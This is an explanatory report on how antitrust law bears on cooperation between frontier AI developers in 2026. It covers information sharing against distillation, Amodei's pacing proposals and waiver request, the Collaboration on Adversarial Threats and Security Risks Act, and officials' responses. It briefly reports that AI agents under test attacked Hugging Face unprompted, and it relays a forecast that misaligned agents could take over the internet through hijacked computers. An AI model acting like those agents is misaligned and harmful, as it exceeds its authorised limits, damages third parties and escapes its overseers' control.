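Later the chairman, Andy Ogles, asked whether antitrust law worried any of the witnesses and whether it needed reform so the country could protect itself more aggressively. Only Meserole replied, saying that "current antitrust guidance" left it unclear what companies could do and that more clarity would be useful. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration 18 months earlier. Ogles invited the witnesses to send him ideas for reform.

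The House Committee on Homeland Security's own summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), leaves all of this out. It quotes Meserole's answer to Fong on the shrinking American lead but stops a few sentences before he brings up antitrust. Someone who read only the written statement and the summary would know that the FMF wanted guidance, but not that its members had left a subject undiscussed.

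Joyce had just described how Google acted against distillation, but she did not answer Ogles's question about antitrust. In January, Google's disruption unit took down IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, which routes traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households. She said this disrupted more than 500 threat actors, who had used the network for malicious distillation and to hide where their attacks came from. She wanted companies to go beyond sharing intelligence and do more of this disruption. As she described it, this was Google's own operation. A company that acts alone does not need a rival's agreement, but it can attack only the networks it has found itself.

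### Shared, held back and never discussed

Bloomberg reported in April that the companies had begun working together against model copying, but Just Security wrote in August that American companies were not collaborating to stop it. Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it helps reconcile these accounts. Both can be right if members shared some information that helped them recognize copiers but made no joint plan for dealing with them. Just Security's wording is too broad if it includes detection.

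What members held back is much less clear. A "conservative approach" suggests that they shared less than they would have liked, or took longer to share it. But Meserole did not say whether lawyers had stopped members from sharing particular kinds of data, such as account records, network addresses or hashed prompts. Nor did he describe a copying campaign that members missed as a result. Companies may also keep information to themselves for business reasons. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or competitive disadvantage.

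His claim about countermeasures is clearer, but it covers only conversations within the FMF up to June 2026, and two members could have talked directly outside the forum. He also did not say that a lawyer had concluded that such a conversation would be illegal. The members had spent a year with lawyers preparing their first agreement, and they could presumably have done the same for distillation, though the copying would have continued in the meantime. His testimony cannot show whether antitrust was their real reason for not doing so.

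Countermeasures could range from routine to legally dangerous. Companies might compare methods of verifying customers' identities, with each still free to choose its own. They might also agree to close the same accounts, which would raise the problem of a joint refusal to deal. An article in Just Security discusses a more ambitious option, in which developers delay copiers by initially giving a new model only to trusted partners. If several companies have comparable models, this works only if all of them hold back, because a copier needs access to just one. The article concedes that such coordination could resemble an output restriction, which is far riskier legally than the information exchange Meserole sought guidance on.

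## Which executives said that antitrust stands in the way of a slowdown?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said most plainly that antitrust law stands in the way of a slowdown. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he proposed that frontier developers jointly limit the pace of AI progress and wrote that the US government would have to issue an antitrust waiver for some of their discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the goal but said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei, but press accounts of their replies describe support for pacing rather than a view of the law. By 30 November, Amodei was asking Congress to regulate the pace directly, which would make an agreement between companies less important.

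### Calls for a slowdown before September

Anthropic had already raised the idea of a joint pause in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor without human help. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already accelerating its own development, and ended the essay by calling for a slowdown. Developers would coordinate and verify the pause. Felstead himself warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

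A lab has little reason to join a pause unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too. But checking also makes the arrangement look more like a cartel. If labs A and B from the earlier example let inspectors confirm that both have stopped training, they have an agreement and a means of policing it.

On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatories and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The employees wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that no one could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted developers to be able to slow down. The endorsements are better evidence of company policy than the signatures, which show what individual employees thought.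 But a company can want the ability to slow down without believing that antitrust law is the obstacle.

Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, described a different obstacle, commercial pressure. He wrote in September that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race in which less conscientious rivals would replace any company that stopped, while a company that continued might help cause enormous harm. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian report based partly on the Associated Press, carried his remarks. Benton was not speaking for Anthropic, but the pressure he described explains why a company would want an agreement with its rivals, and antitrust law restricts such agreements.

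### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation. He was also alarmed that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with human intentions, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The forecast matters to the request for a waiver because a danger only months away leaves little time to pass a law.

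Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that proposals to slow down had made little sense in 2023, mainly for the practical rather than legal reason that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

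His plan had three steps, which he called embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. Companies and governments did not have to take them strictly in order.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists with the kind of access that employees have. Amodei suggested METR, an organization that tests AI models, and offered desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the banking model does not require competitors to coordinate, so this part of the plan raises little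 antitrust difficulty.

Antitrust law becomes a problem at the step of democratic coordination, in which frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that the limits might apply to the computing power companies use for training, the structure of their training runs, and their use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. The firm also describes a capability checkpoint. For instance, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further.

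These limits would restrain competition to different degrees. Suppose labs A and B agree to cap the computing power each will use to train its next model. Each would know roughly how far the other could advance, and neither could gain much by investing more. A court might well treat this as an output restriction. Under a checkpoint, by contrast, a lab that obtained its certifications early could go ahead while its rival was still working on them. The labs would still compete, partly on how quickly they could make a powerful model safe, though a checkpoint that no lab could pass would work much like a halt.

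Holland & Knight says that a court would view a promise to slow capability development collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer but might not slow anyone down, which is a problem for Amodei.

Under global coordination, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed the difficulty of verifying that other countries complied. Governments would take this step, whereas Section 1 concerns agreements between firms.

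### What would the waiver permit?

Amodei referred to antitrust in several parts of the essay, with varying wording. Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he wrote that coordination could take place "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, quotes him as writing that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". The most specific wording is in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, which reports that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

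The waiver Amodei described would come from the US government and cover conversations between companies. He did not specify in these passages whether the Department of Justice, the FTC, the president or Congress would grant it, or which kinds of conversation it would cover.

A waiver for conversations could be much narrower than a waiver for agreements. Under Section 1, the offense lies in an agreement between rivals, and talking alone is not enough. If two labs discussed a limit on computing power without agreeing to one, and both later slowed down, a customer could still use the meeting as evidence of a secret agreement. A waiver for conversations could reduce that risk, but read literally, it would not allow the labs to adopt the limit. They would need a broader waiver to do that, or a law that imposed the limit on them. The footnote is broader because it concerns the coordination itself.

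Others have described the request in different ways. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that Amodei wanted a waiver to let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Știrile ProTV reports that the government might grant waivers to let American companies coordinate and set safety standards without breaking antitrust law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* also refers to jointly developed safety standards. Miller's version is closer to the real legal problem, because two labs can probably design a common safety test under existing law but take a serious risk if they discuss how fast each will develop its next model.

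Amodei called some coordination "legally challenging" and mentioned antitrust reasons and restrictions, but in the passages quoted here he did not refer to Section 1, treble damages or criminal prosecution. PYMNTS writes, in its own paraphrase, that companies would risk "accusations of unlawful collusion".

The waiver still went well beyond the guidance on safety standards that Anthropic had requested in 2023. Amodei now wanted the government to lift antitrust law for some discussions about the speed of development.

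Government mediation, the alternative Amodei mentioned, could take at least two forms, and his words "mediate or at least enable" allow for both. An official could host a meeting and keep the participants to safety matters. That might discourage them from discussing prices, but a private plaintiff could still challenge any agreement they reached, because it would be their own. Alternatively, an official could collect each company's views separately and then propose a binding rule, so that the companies would be following a rule rather than their own agreement.

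Amodei did not consider a waiver the best solution even in September. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a critical article in The American Conservative, quotes him as writing that the most effective method of pacing was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. A waiver cannot do this, so if labs A and B used one to agree on a limit, Lab C could ignore it and overtake them.

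Amodei had also complained, however, that regulation takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI models, meanwhile, had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Someone who believes that regulation works best but that governments are slow has a reason to ask for a waiver in the meantime, though Amodei may not have reasoned this way.

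### How Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied

According to Miller, the other chief executives, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, "endorsed variations within hours". This description doesn't specify how much of the plan each of them accepted.

Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, Townhall reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He therefore mentioned antitrust, but not as something that would stop his company. He may have believed that the cooperation he planned was already lawful, or been willing to accept some legal risk.

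The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for them to discuss it, The Indian Express reports, citing Bloomberg. Lehane was describing company policy, so OpenAI and Anthropic had taken noticeably different public positions within four days.

Amodei and Lehane may not have disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted a waiver for "certain kinds" of safety conversations, whereas Lehane was speaking of safety conversations in general. They could both be right if the three companies had been comparing test results or discussing how to prevent another incident like the one in July. If the companies had been discussing limits on development, Lehane's assurance would be much harder to defend. His account also shows that antitrust law had not stopped Anthropic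 from talking to its two main rivals for weeks before its chief executive asked for the waiver.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, on its own after the July incident, according to Holland & Knight. It needed no exemption to do so. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption would have posed no legal problem if he meant only more unilateral decisions like these. But several weeks of discussions with competitors are harder to present as independent action. Four consumers cited his remark and Lehane's when they sued the companies on 18 September.

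President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman responded indirectly by saying that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This appealed to the president's ambition, and an antitrust waiver would depend on his administration.

Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Il Foglio, without mentioning antitrust or any particular step of the plan. He could have been agreeing with Amodei's warning, his proposed limits or his request for a waiver. Musk's company, xAI, was not part of the three-way talks that Lehane described.

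Hassabis expressed support for the proposal, according to Alberto. This is even weaker evidence about antitrust than Musk's post, because general support does not show what he thought of the waiver. Google DeepMind took part in the talks about safety, according to Lehane. Hassabis may have considered those talks lawful, but his company's participation does not show whether he thought a joint slowdown would be.

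Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to the waiver itself. He wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not be allowed to write the rules for such an important technology, The Indian Express reports. Cohere would have to follow limits that its larger rivals had negotiated, perhaps without Cohere present. Gomez treated antitrust law as a protection for companies like his own, and like Amodei, he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

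### The turn to legislation in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined federal legislation based on five principles. Three would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing itself.

The law would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, according to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, internal use or even training.

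The speed limit would slow the process by which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already makes any new model that advances the frontier wait 14 days before contributing to research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a lab finished such a model on 1 March, the model could start work on its successor on 15 March under Anthropic's rule, but not until 30 April under a 60-day law or 30 May under a 90-day one. Staff could study the model in the meantime.

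This proposal shows most clearly how legislation would change the antitrust question. Labs A and B might well want a waiver before privately agreeing to a 60-day wait, because they would be jointly restricting a method of research. If Congress imposed the wait, they would be obeying the law. Lab C would also have to wait, which a private agreement between A and B could not ensure.

In November, Amodei also summarized a step of his September plan in new terms. He had originally written that frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. He now wrote that "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". The new wording puts governments first and has them help set the pace, whereas before they mainly enabled companies to set it. It may only be shorthand, but it fits the rest of his proposals.

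Amodei's five principles do not include a waiver, but he may still have wanted one, since a waiver could form part of the fifth principle, pacing, if companies agreed on some limits themselves. His emphasis had shifted from permission for companies to duties for companies, though less than it appears, since he had already called regulation the most effective method in September. He had publicly asked for a narrow waiver, but other efforts to obtain legal relief went further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

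In the second essay, he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Neither statement contradicts the request for an antitrust waiver, because it would protect companies from claims about lost competition, not from claims about a dangerous product. But if self-regulation is inadequate, an agreement between the same companies can only be a partial remedy, even with a waiver.

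Amodei also opposed a complete pause for non-legal reasons. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi replied that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, antitrust law is irrelevant to his rejection of a pause and matters only to the milder limits he supports.

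Embedding evaluators, the step that needed no agreement between rivals, also proved difficult. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in but gave them less access than employees have, because the labs needed to protect their intellectual property. This affects any future limits on pace, because Amodei was relying on evaluators to verify them. An antitrust waiver would not solve the problem, since a company allowed to talk to its rivals may still want to keep its methods secret from them.

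Legislation would not satisfy everyone who feared a cartel. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating the few labs able to afford large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut others out. His criticism resembles Gomez's objection to the waiver. A statute can remove the companies' antitrust liability and still reduce competition.

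Meanwhile, Anthropic slowed down alone. It postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

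Anthropic needed no waiver for such a delay, but acting alone has a commercial cost. Amodei had hoped to avoid that cost through coordination, which he said would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic could not count on its competitors to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Hassabis's support for pacing in September evidently had not committed Google to holding back new models that autumn.

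## What change in the law was sought, and how did officials answer?

Developers and their supporters asked for guidance from the antitrust agencies, a government waiver and a new statute. Anthropic requested guidance in 2023, Amodei proposed a waiver in September 2026, and Google endorsed a bill that would protect both exchanges of safety information and agreements to delay. Current and former antitrust officials answered that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. The Department of Justice was considering guidance, while the FTC chairman was suspicious of an exemption. In the remarks that the press and lawyers quoted, no official said that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down.

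### Whom would each remedy bind?

Guidance would bind almost no one. It describes only how the agencies intend to use their own powers, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. It is therefore most useful for conduct that is probably already lawful, such as exchanging malicious prompts, where company lawyers mainly need reassurance.

A statute would bind the courts and so affect everyone who can sue. Congress can exempt certain conduct from federal and state antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. A customer could still sue labs A and B, but would lose if the labs showed that the statute covered their conduct.

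The effect of a waiver would depend on who granted it and under what authority. American antitrust law has no general procedure for an official to suspend it for a group of companies. If the Department of Justice promised not to act against certain conversations, the promise would work like guidance, and private plaintiffs could still sue. The Mondaq analysis makes a similar point with an example from labor law. The FTC's January 2025 policy statement on workers who organize to protect their interests interpreted an exemption that already existed in statute, and an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption by interpretation.

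### What legal form could a waiver take?

The simplest form would be a business review letter covering what the labs wanted to discuss, who would attend and which subjects they would avoid. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing options offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

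The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection from antitrust law. According to a guide from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, Title VII of the Act allows voluntary agreements between industries to prepare for a future crisis, as well as plans of action that support national defense in ways that would normally violate antitrust law. Under section 708, the president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it. The government can then consult companies and sponsor an agreement between them. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the chairman of the FTC and find that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or without one.

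Section 708 gives a company that follows an approved agreement a defense against civil and criminal antitrust actions, including private suits and suits under similar state laws. The company must prove that it complied, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 could therefore give labs A and B much of the protection that a business review letter cannot, and Congress would not need to pass a new law.

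This procedure would fit Amodei's phrase "government mediation" well, since officials would initiate and supervise the agreement. The labs would therefore need an administration that saw a threat to national defense and wanted a joint response. That seems more likely for foreign copying of American models than for a general slowdown, which President Trump had rejected. The attorney general would also have to consult Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who spoke against an exemption within days of Amodei's essay.

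### The 2026 inquiry into new guidelines

The agencies had begun to consider new guidance months before Amodei asked for a waiver. In February 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry to help decide whether to reintroduce guidance based on the guidelines they had withdrawn in December 2024. The Justice Department (2026) said that such guidance would give businesses the predictability and confidence to collaborate while avoiding conduct that raises prices or stifles innovation. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July newsletter article from aicentral, reports that Ferguson called the withdrawal a decision "made entirely out of spite and resentment" that had left millions of businesses in the dark.

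The inquiry covered the whole economy. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agencies asked which topics, new technologies and business models needed more guidance, and which legal, economic or technological developments they should consider. They gave algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and labor collaborations as examples of new subjects. Safety cooperation between AI developers could come under information sharing, but someone would have to raise it.

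The Competitive Enterprise Institute wrote specifically to ask for guidance on collaborating on AI safety and security. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about four categories of AI collaboration, one of which combined technical standards, safety testing and interoperability (making different systems work together). Just Security lists similar requests from the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and the Law Reform Institute, which had drafted its own legislative proposal.

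That list includes neither a frontier developer nor the FMF. It is only a selection, so a developer may have filed a comment that *Just Security* left out or that dealt with other subjects. Still, the inquiry was the most direct way to ask for the guidance that Anthropic had requested in 2023. Comments closed in May, and before mid-June Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance would help the FMF's members.

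In *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, proposed a framework based partly on market shares and on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index measures concentration by adding the squares of all firms' market shares, so four firms with 25% each would give 4 × 25², or 2,500. The firm said the framework would not burden startups, which fall well below the relevant thresholds.

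Market-share thresholds would help the leading labs less. In *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics recommended restoring the old safe harbor for firms with a combined share of up to 20 percent and adding one of up to 25 percent for research and development. Two labs with 15 percent of the market each would exceed both limits. Their joint safety research could still be lawful, but their lawyers would still have to assess it case by case.

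In *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong enforcement, accepted that collaborations between competitors can bring better products to market faster. But it warned that they pose a serious risk of harm, particularly where they mask per se violations.

In April the Trump administration pledged to enable the private sector to coordinate better against distillation, but according to *Just Security*, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by early August. In September the head of the Antitrust Division indicated that guidance on AI safety was under consideration. Antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce were still recommending such guidance in mid-November, which suggests that the agencies had not yet published any.

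### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Congress was working on a stronger remedy at the same time. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the House version. Latta had proposed similar language in June in the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were therefore working on an exemption well before Amodei's essay made the subject prominent.

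The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would apply only to six "covered" risks:

- that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security
- that AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
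- that AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a serious effect on security or public health
- that people responsible for an AI system substantially lose their ability to oversee, restrict or shut it down
- that AI improves itself, or other AI, autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms
- that AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk, or that serves one of the four countries

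The list is broad, but it does not cover everything that developers call safety. For example, two labs that agreed to withhold a chatbot because it encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves would probably have to rely on ordinary antitrust law. The bill does explicitly cover distillation, because its definition of unauthorized access includes systematic querying designed to replicate a model's capabilities. That would settle much of the doubt that FMF members had about discussing the subject.

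#### Exchanging information and help

The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without violating antitrust law. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one lab could lend engineers to another as well as warn it. The bill would not protect price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. A company that received information would have to use it for a security purpose and maintain reasonable internal controls on other uses.

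The companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. They could have other motives, as long as these accounted for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. Exclusive purpose could be hard to prove in distillation cases. If two labs compared account records to identify a Chinese group copying their models, they would be protecting both national security and their own revenue. A plaintiff could argue that the commercial motive was substantial, and the bill leaves courts to decide where the limit lies.

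The protection is an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. The sponsors describe it differently. In a one-page summary also titled *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office calls it a "targeted affirmative defense", whereas Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) calls it a narrowly tailored safe harbor. Schiff's description is more exact. A company might have to produce internal documents and witnesses before a court accepted the defense, so the bill would reduce the chance of losing a private suit more than the chance of facing one.

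The defense would also apply to claims under state antitrust laws, to the extent that those laws are consistent with federal ones, because the bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cybersecurity act. The bill expressly preserves private suits over conduct it does not exempt.

#### Agreeing to a delay

The bill would go much further than guidance on information sharing because it would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Labs A and B could agree on their 1 March release date if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. Because autonomous improvement is a covered risk, the bill might also protect an agreement to slow AI systems' work on their own successors, which comes close to the limits Amodei proposed in September.

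The sponsors presented the bill as narrower than its text. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office describes the protected delays as limits on deploying "high-risk AI models", although the text also covers development and training and has no separate category of high-risk models. Latta's more cautious June amendment protected exchanges of information for coordinating strategies to delay AI, while the July bill expressly protects the agreements themselves.

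An article in *Just Security*, written by people who worked on the proposal, describes a less dramatic use of this provision. An executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might want to allow more time, but each could fear losing customers if it waited alone. Under the bill, they could all agree to wait 90 days, for example, if they could tie the delay to a covered risk.

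Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division in writing. They would have to identify the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, so a general statement that AI was moving too fast would probably not be enough. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period in which the Department could object.

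The notice would also be confidential. The Department could use it only in connection with an injunction and would have to withhold it from the public, even in response to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies might otherwise hesitate to describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. But confidentiality would also make abuse harder for outsiders to detect. Customers, smaller rivals and state officials might never learn that a delay was a joint decision, which would leave them unable to challenge the agreement. *Just Security* argues that the safeguards together make abuse highly unlikely.

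The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the conduct. The exemption would protect the companies only if they proved their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even then, the court could stop them if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, if two labs paused training because they feared losing control of their next models, the attorney general could argue that the pause would let a Chinese developer overtake them. The bill also treats that as a security risk if it significantly threatens the United States. An administration opposed to a slowdown could therefore challenge one, but it would need evidence that persuaded a judge.

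#### Who supported the bill, and where it stands

Google was the only frontier developer among the 14 endorsers that Schiff's office listed. John Connell, a Google vice president for government affairs, said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and collaborating on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". He did not mention coordinated delays in his published statement, so Google's endorsement is weak evidence that it wanted permission for a joint slowdown.

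OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the FMF were not on the list of endorsers. The FMF's policy against lobbying may explain its absence, and the companies may have supported the bill privately. Two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Association for Competitive Technology, endorsed it. Most of the other endorsers were policy and advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported an exemption, seemed to doubt the companies' explanation for their silence, saying that once they could coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

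The bill is S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. Each version went to that house's Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In late August the referral was still the last recorded action on the House bill. In November the Chamber's experts were debating whether Congress should create an exemption at all, so the bill had evidently not settled the question.

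### What did antitrust officials reply?

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, responded to the debate on X on 14 September, a few days after Amodei called for a waiver. According to the Mondaq analysis, she argued that existing laws could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Her argument concerns what a company owes the public when it sells an unsafe product, whereas Amodei was asking whether companies could agree with one another to develop more slowly.

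Ferguson spoke the next day at Georgetown University in Washington. He did not name Anthropic, and he said that he was giving his personal opinion and that President Trump would set federal AI policy. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for many new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought companies wanted barriers to entry to protect themselves from challengers, and he compared this to digging a moat.

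Ferguson's argument depends on the combined effect of regulation and an antitrust exemption. A new developer may struggle to afford the audits and tests that regulation requires, while an exemption would let established developers coordinate. Each measure could make the other more harmful to competition. The criticism applied directly to Amodei, who had asked for a waiver and also called regulation the most effective way to pace AI. Ferguson challenged the motive and likely effect of an exemption, but he did not address in those remarks whether labs could already exchange safety data or whether an agreed slowdown would be legal. A later Law360 headline attributed the term "moat-digging" to the Trump administration, but Ferguson was speaking for himself when he used it in September.

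Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who heads the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, was more receptive. At an event in New York, in remarks that *Insurance Journal* republished from Bloomberg on 21 September, he suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety and alluded to the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a precedent. He said that anyone at a frontier lab who wanted to raise a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting would let the Department learn exactly what a company wanted to do, but the company would have no written assurance unless a letter or guidance followed.

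Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, gave the most direct answer on 19 September in an interview on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. He said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. According to the *Mondaq* analysis, he distinguished lawful threat sharing from an exemption that might shelter cartel-like conduct.

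Much of this is compatible with what developers had said. Anthropic thought in 2023 that current law allowed some coordination on standards, and Lehane of OpenAI said in September 2026 that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. Officials and companies could agree about the law on these points and still disagree about how much reassurance company lawyers need. Khan and Kanter were partly responsible for the lawyers' uncertainty, since the two agencies they led withdrew the old guidelines without replacing them.

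Amodei and Kanter disagreed mainly about pacing. Amodei believed that competition prevents any single company from slowing down enough, so companies must act together. Kanter denied that they need to coordinate to make safe products. The dispute is partly over whether a company that spends an extra year on safety can survive commercially, and whether its delay helps if its rivals keep going. Legal analysis would not settle these factual questions. The two men may be closer on the law than they appear, since Amodei called some forms of coordination legally difficult and Kanter objected to giving cartel-like conduct special protection.

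### The Chamber of Commerce exchange

On 17 November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate that addressed pacing more directly than most of the officials had. The Chamber asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons. The experts could argue that existing principles were adequate or that companies needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber quoted the answers without naming the experts or saying how many took part, so the debate is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion.

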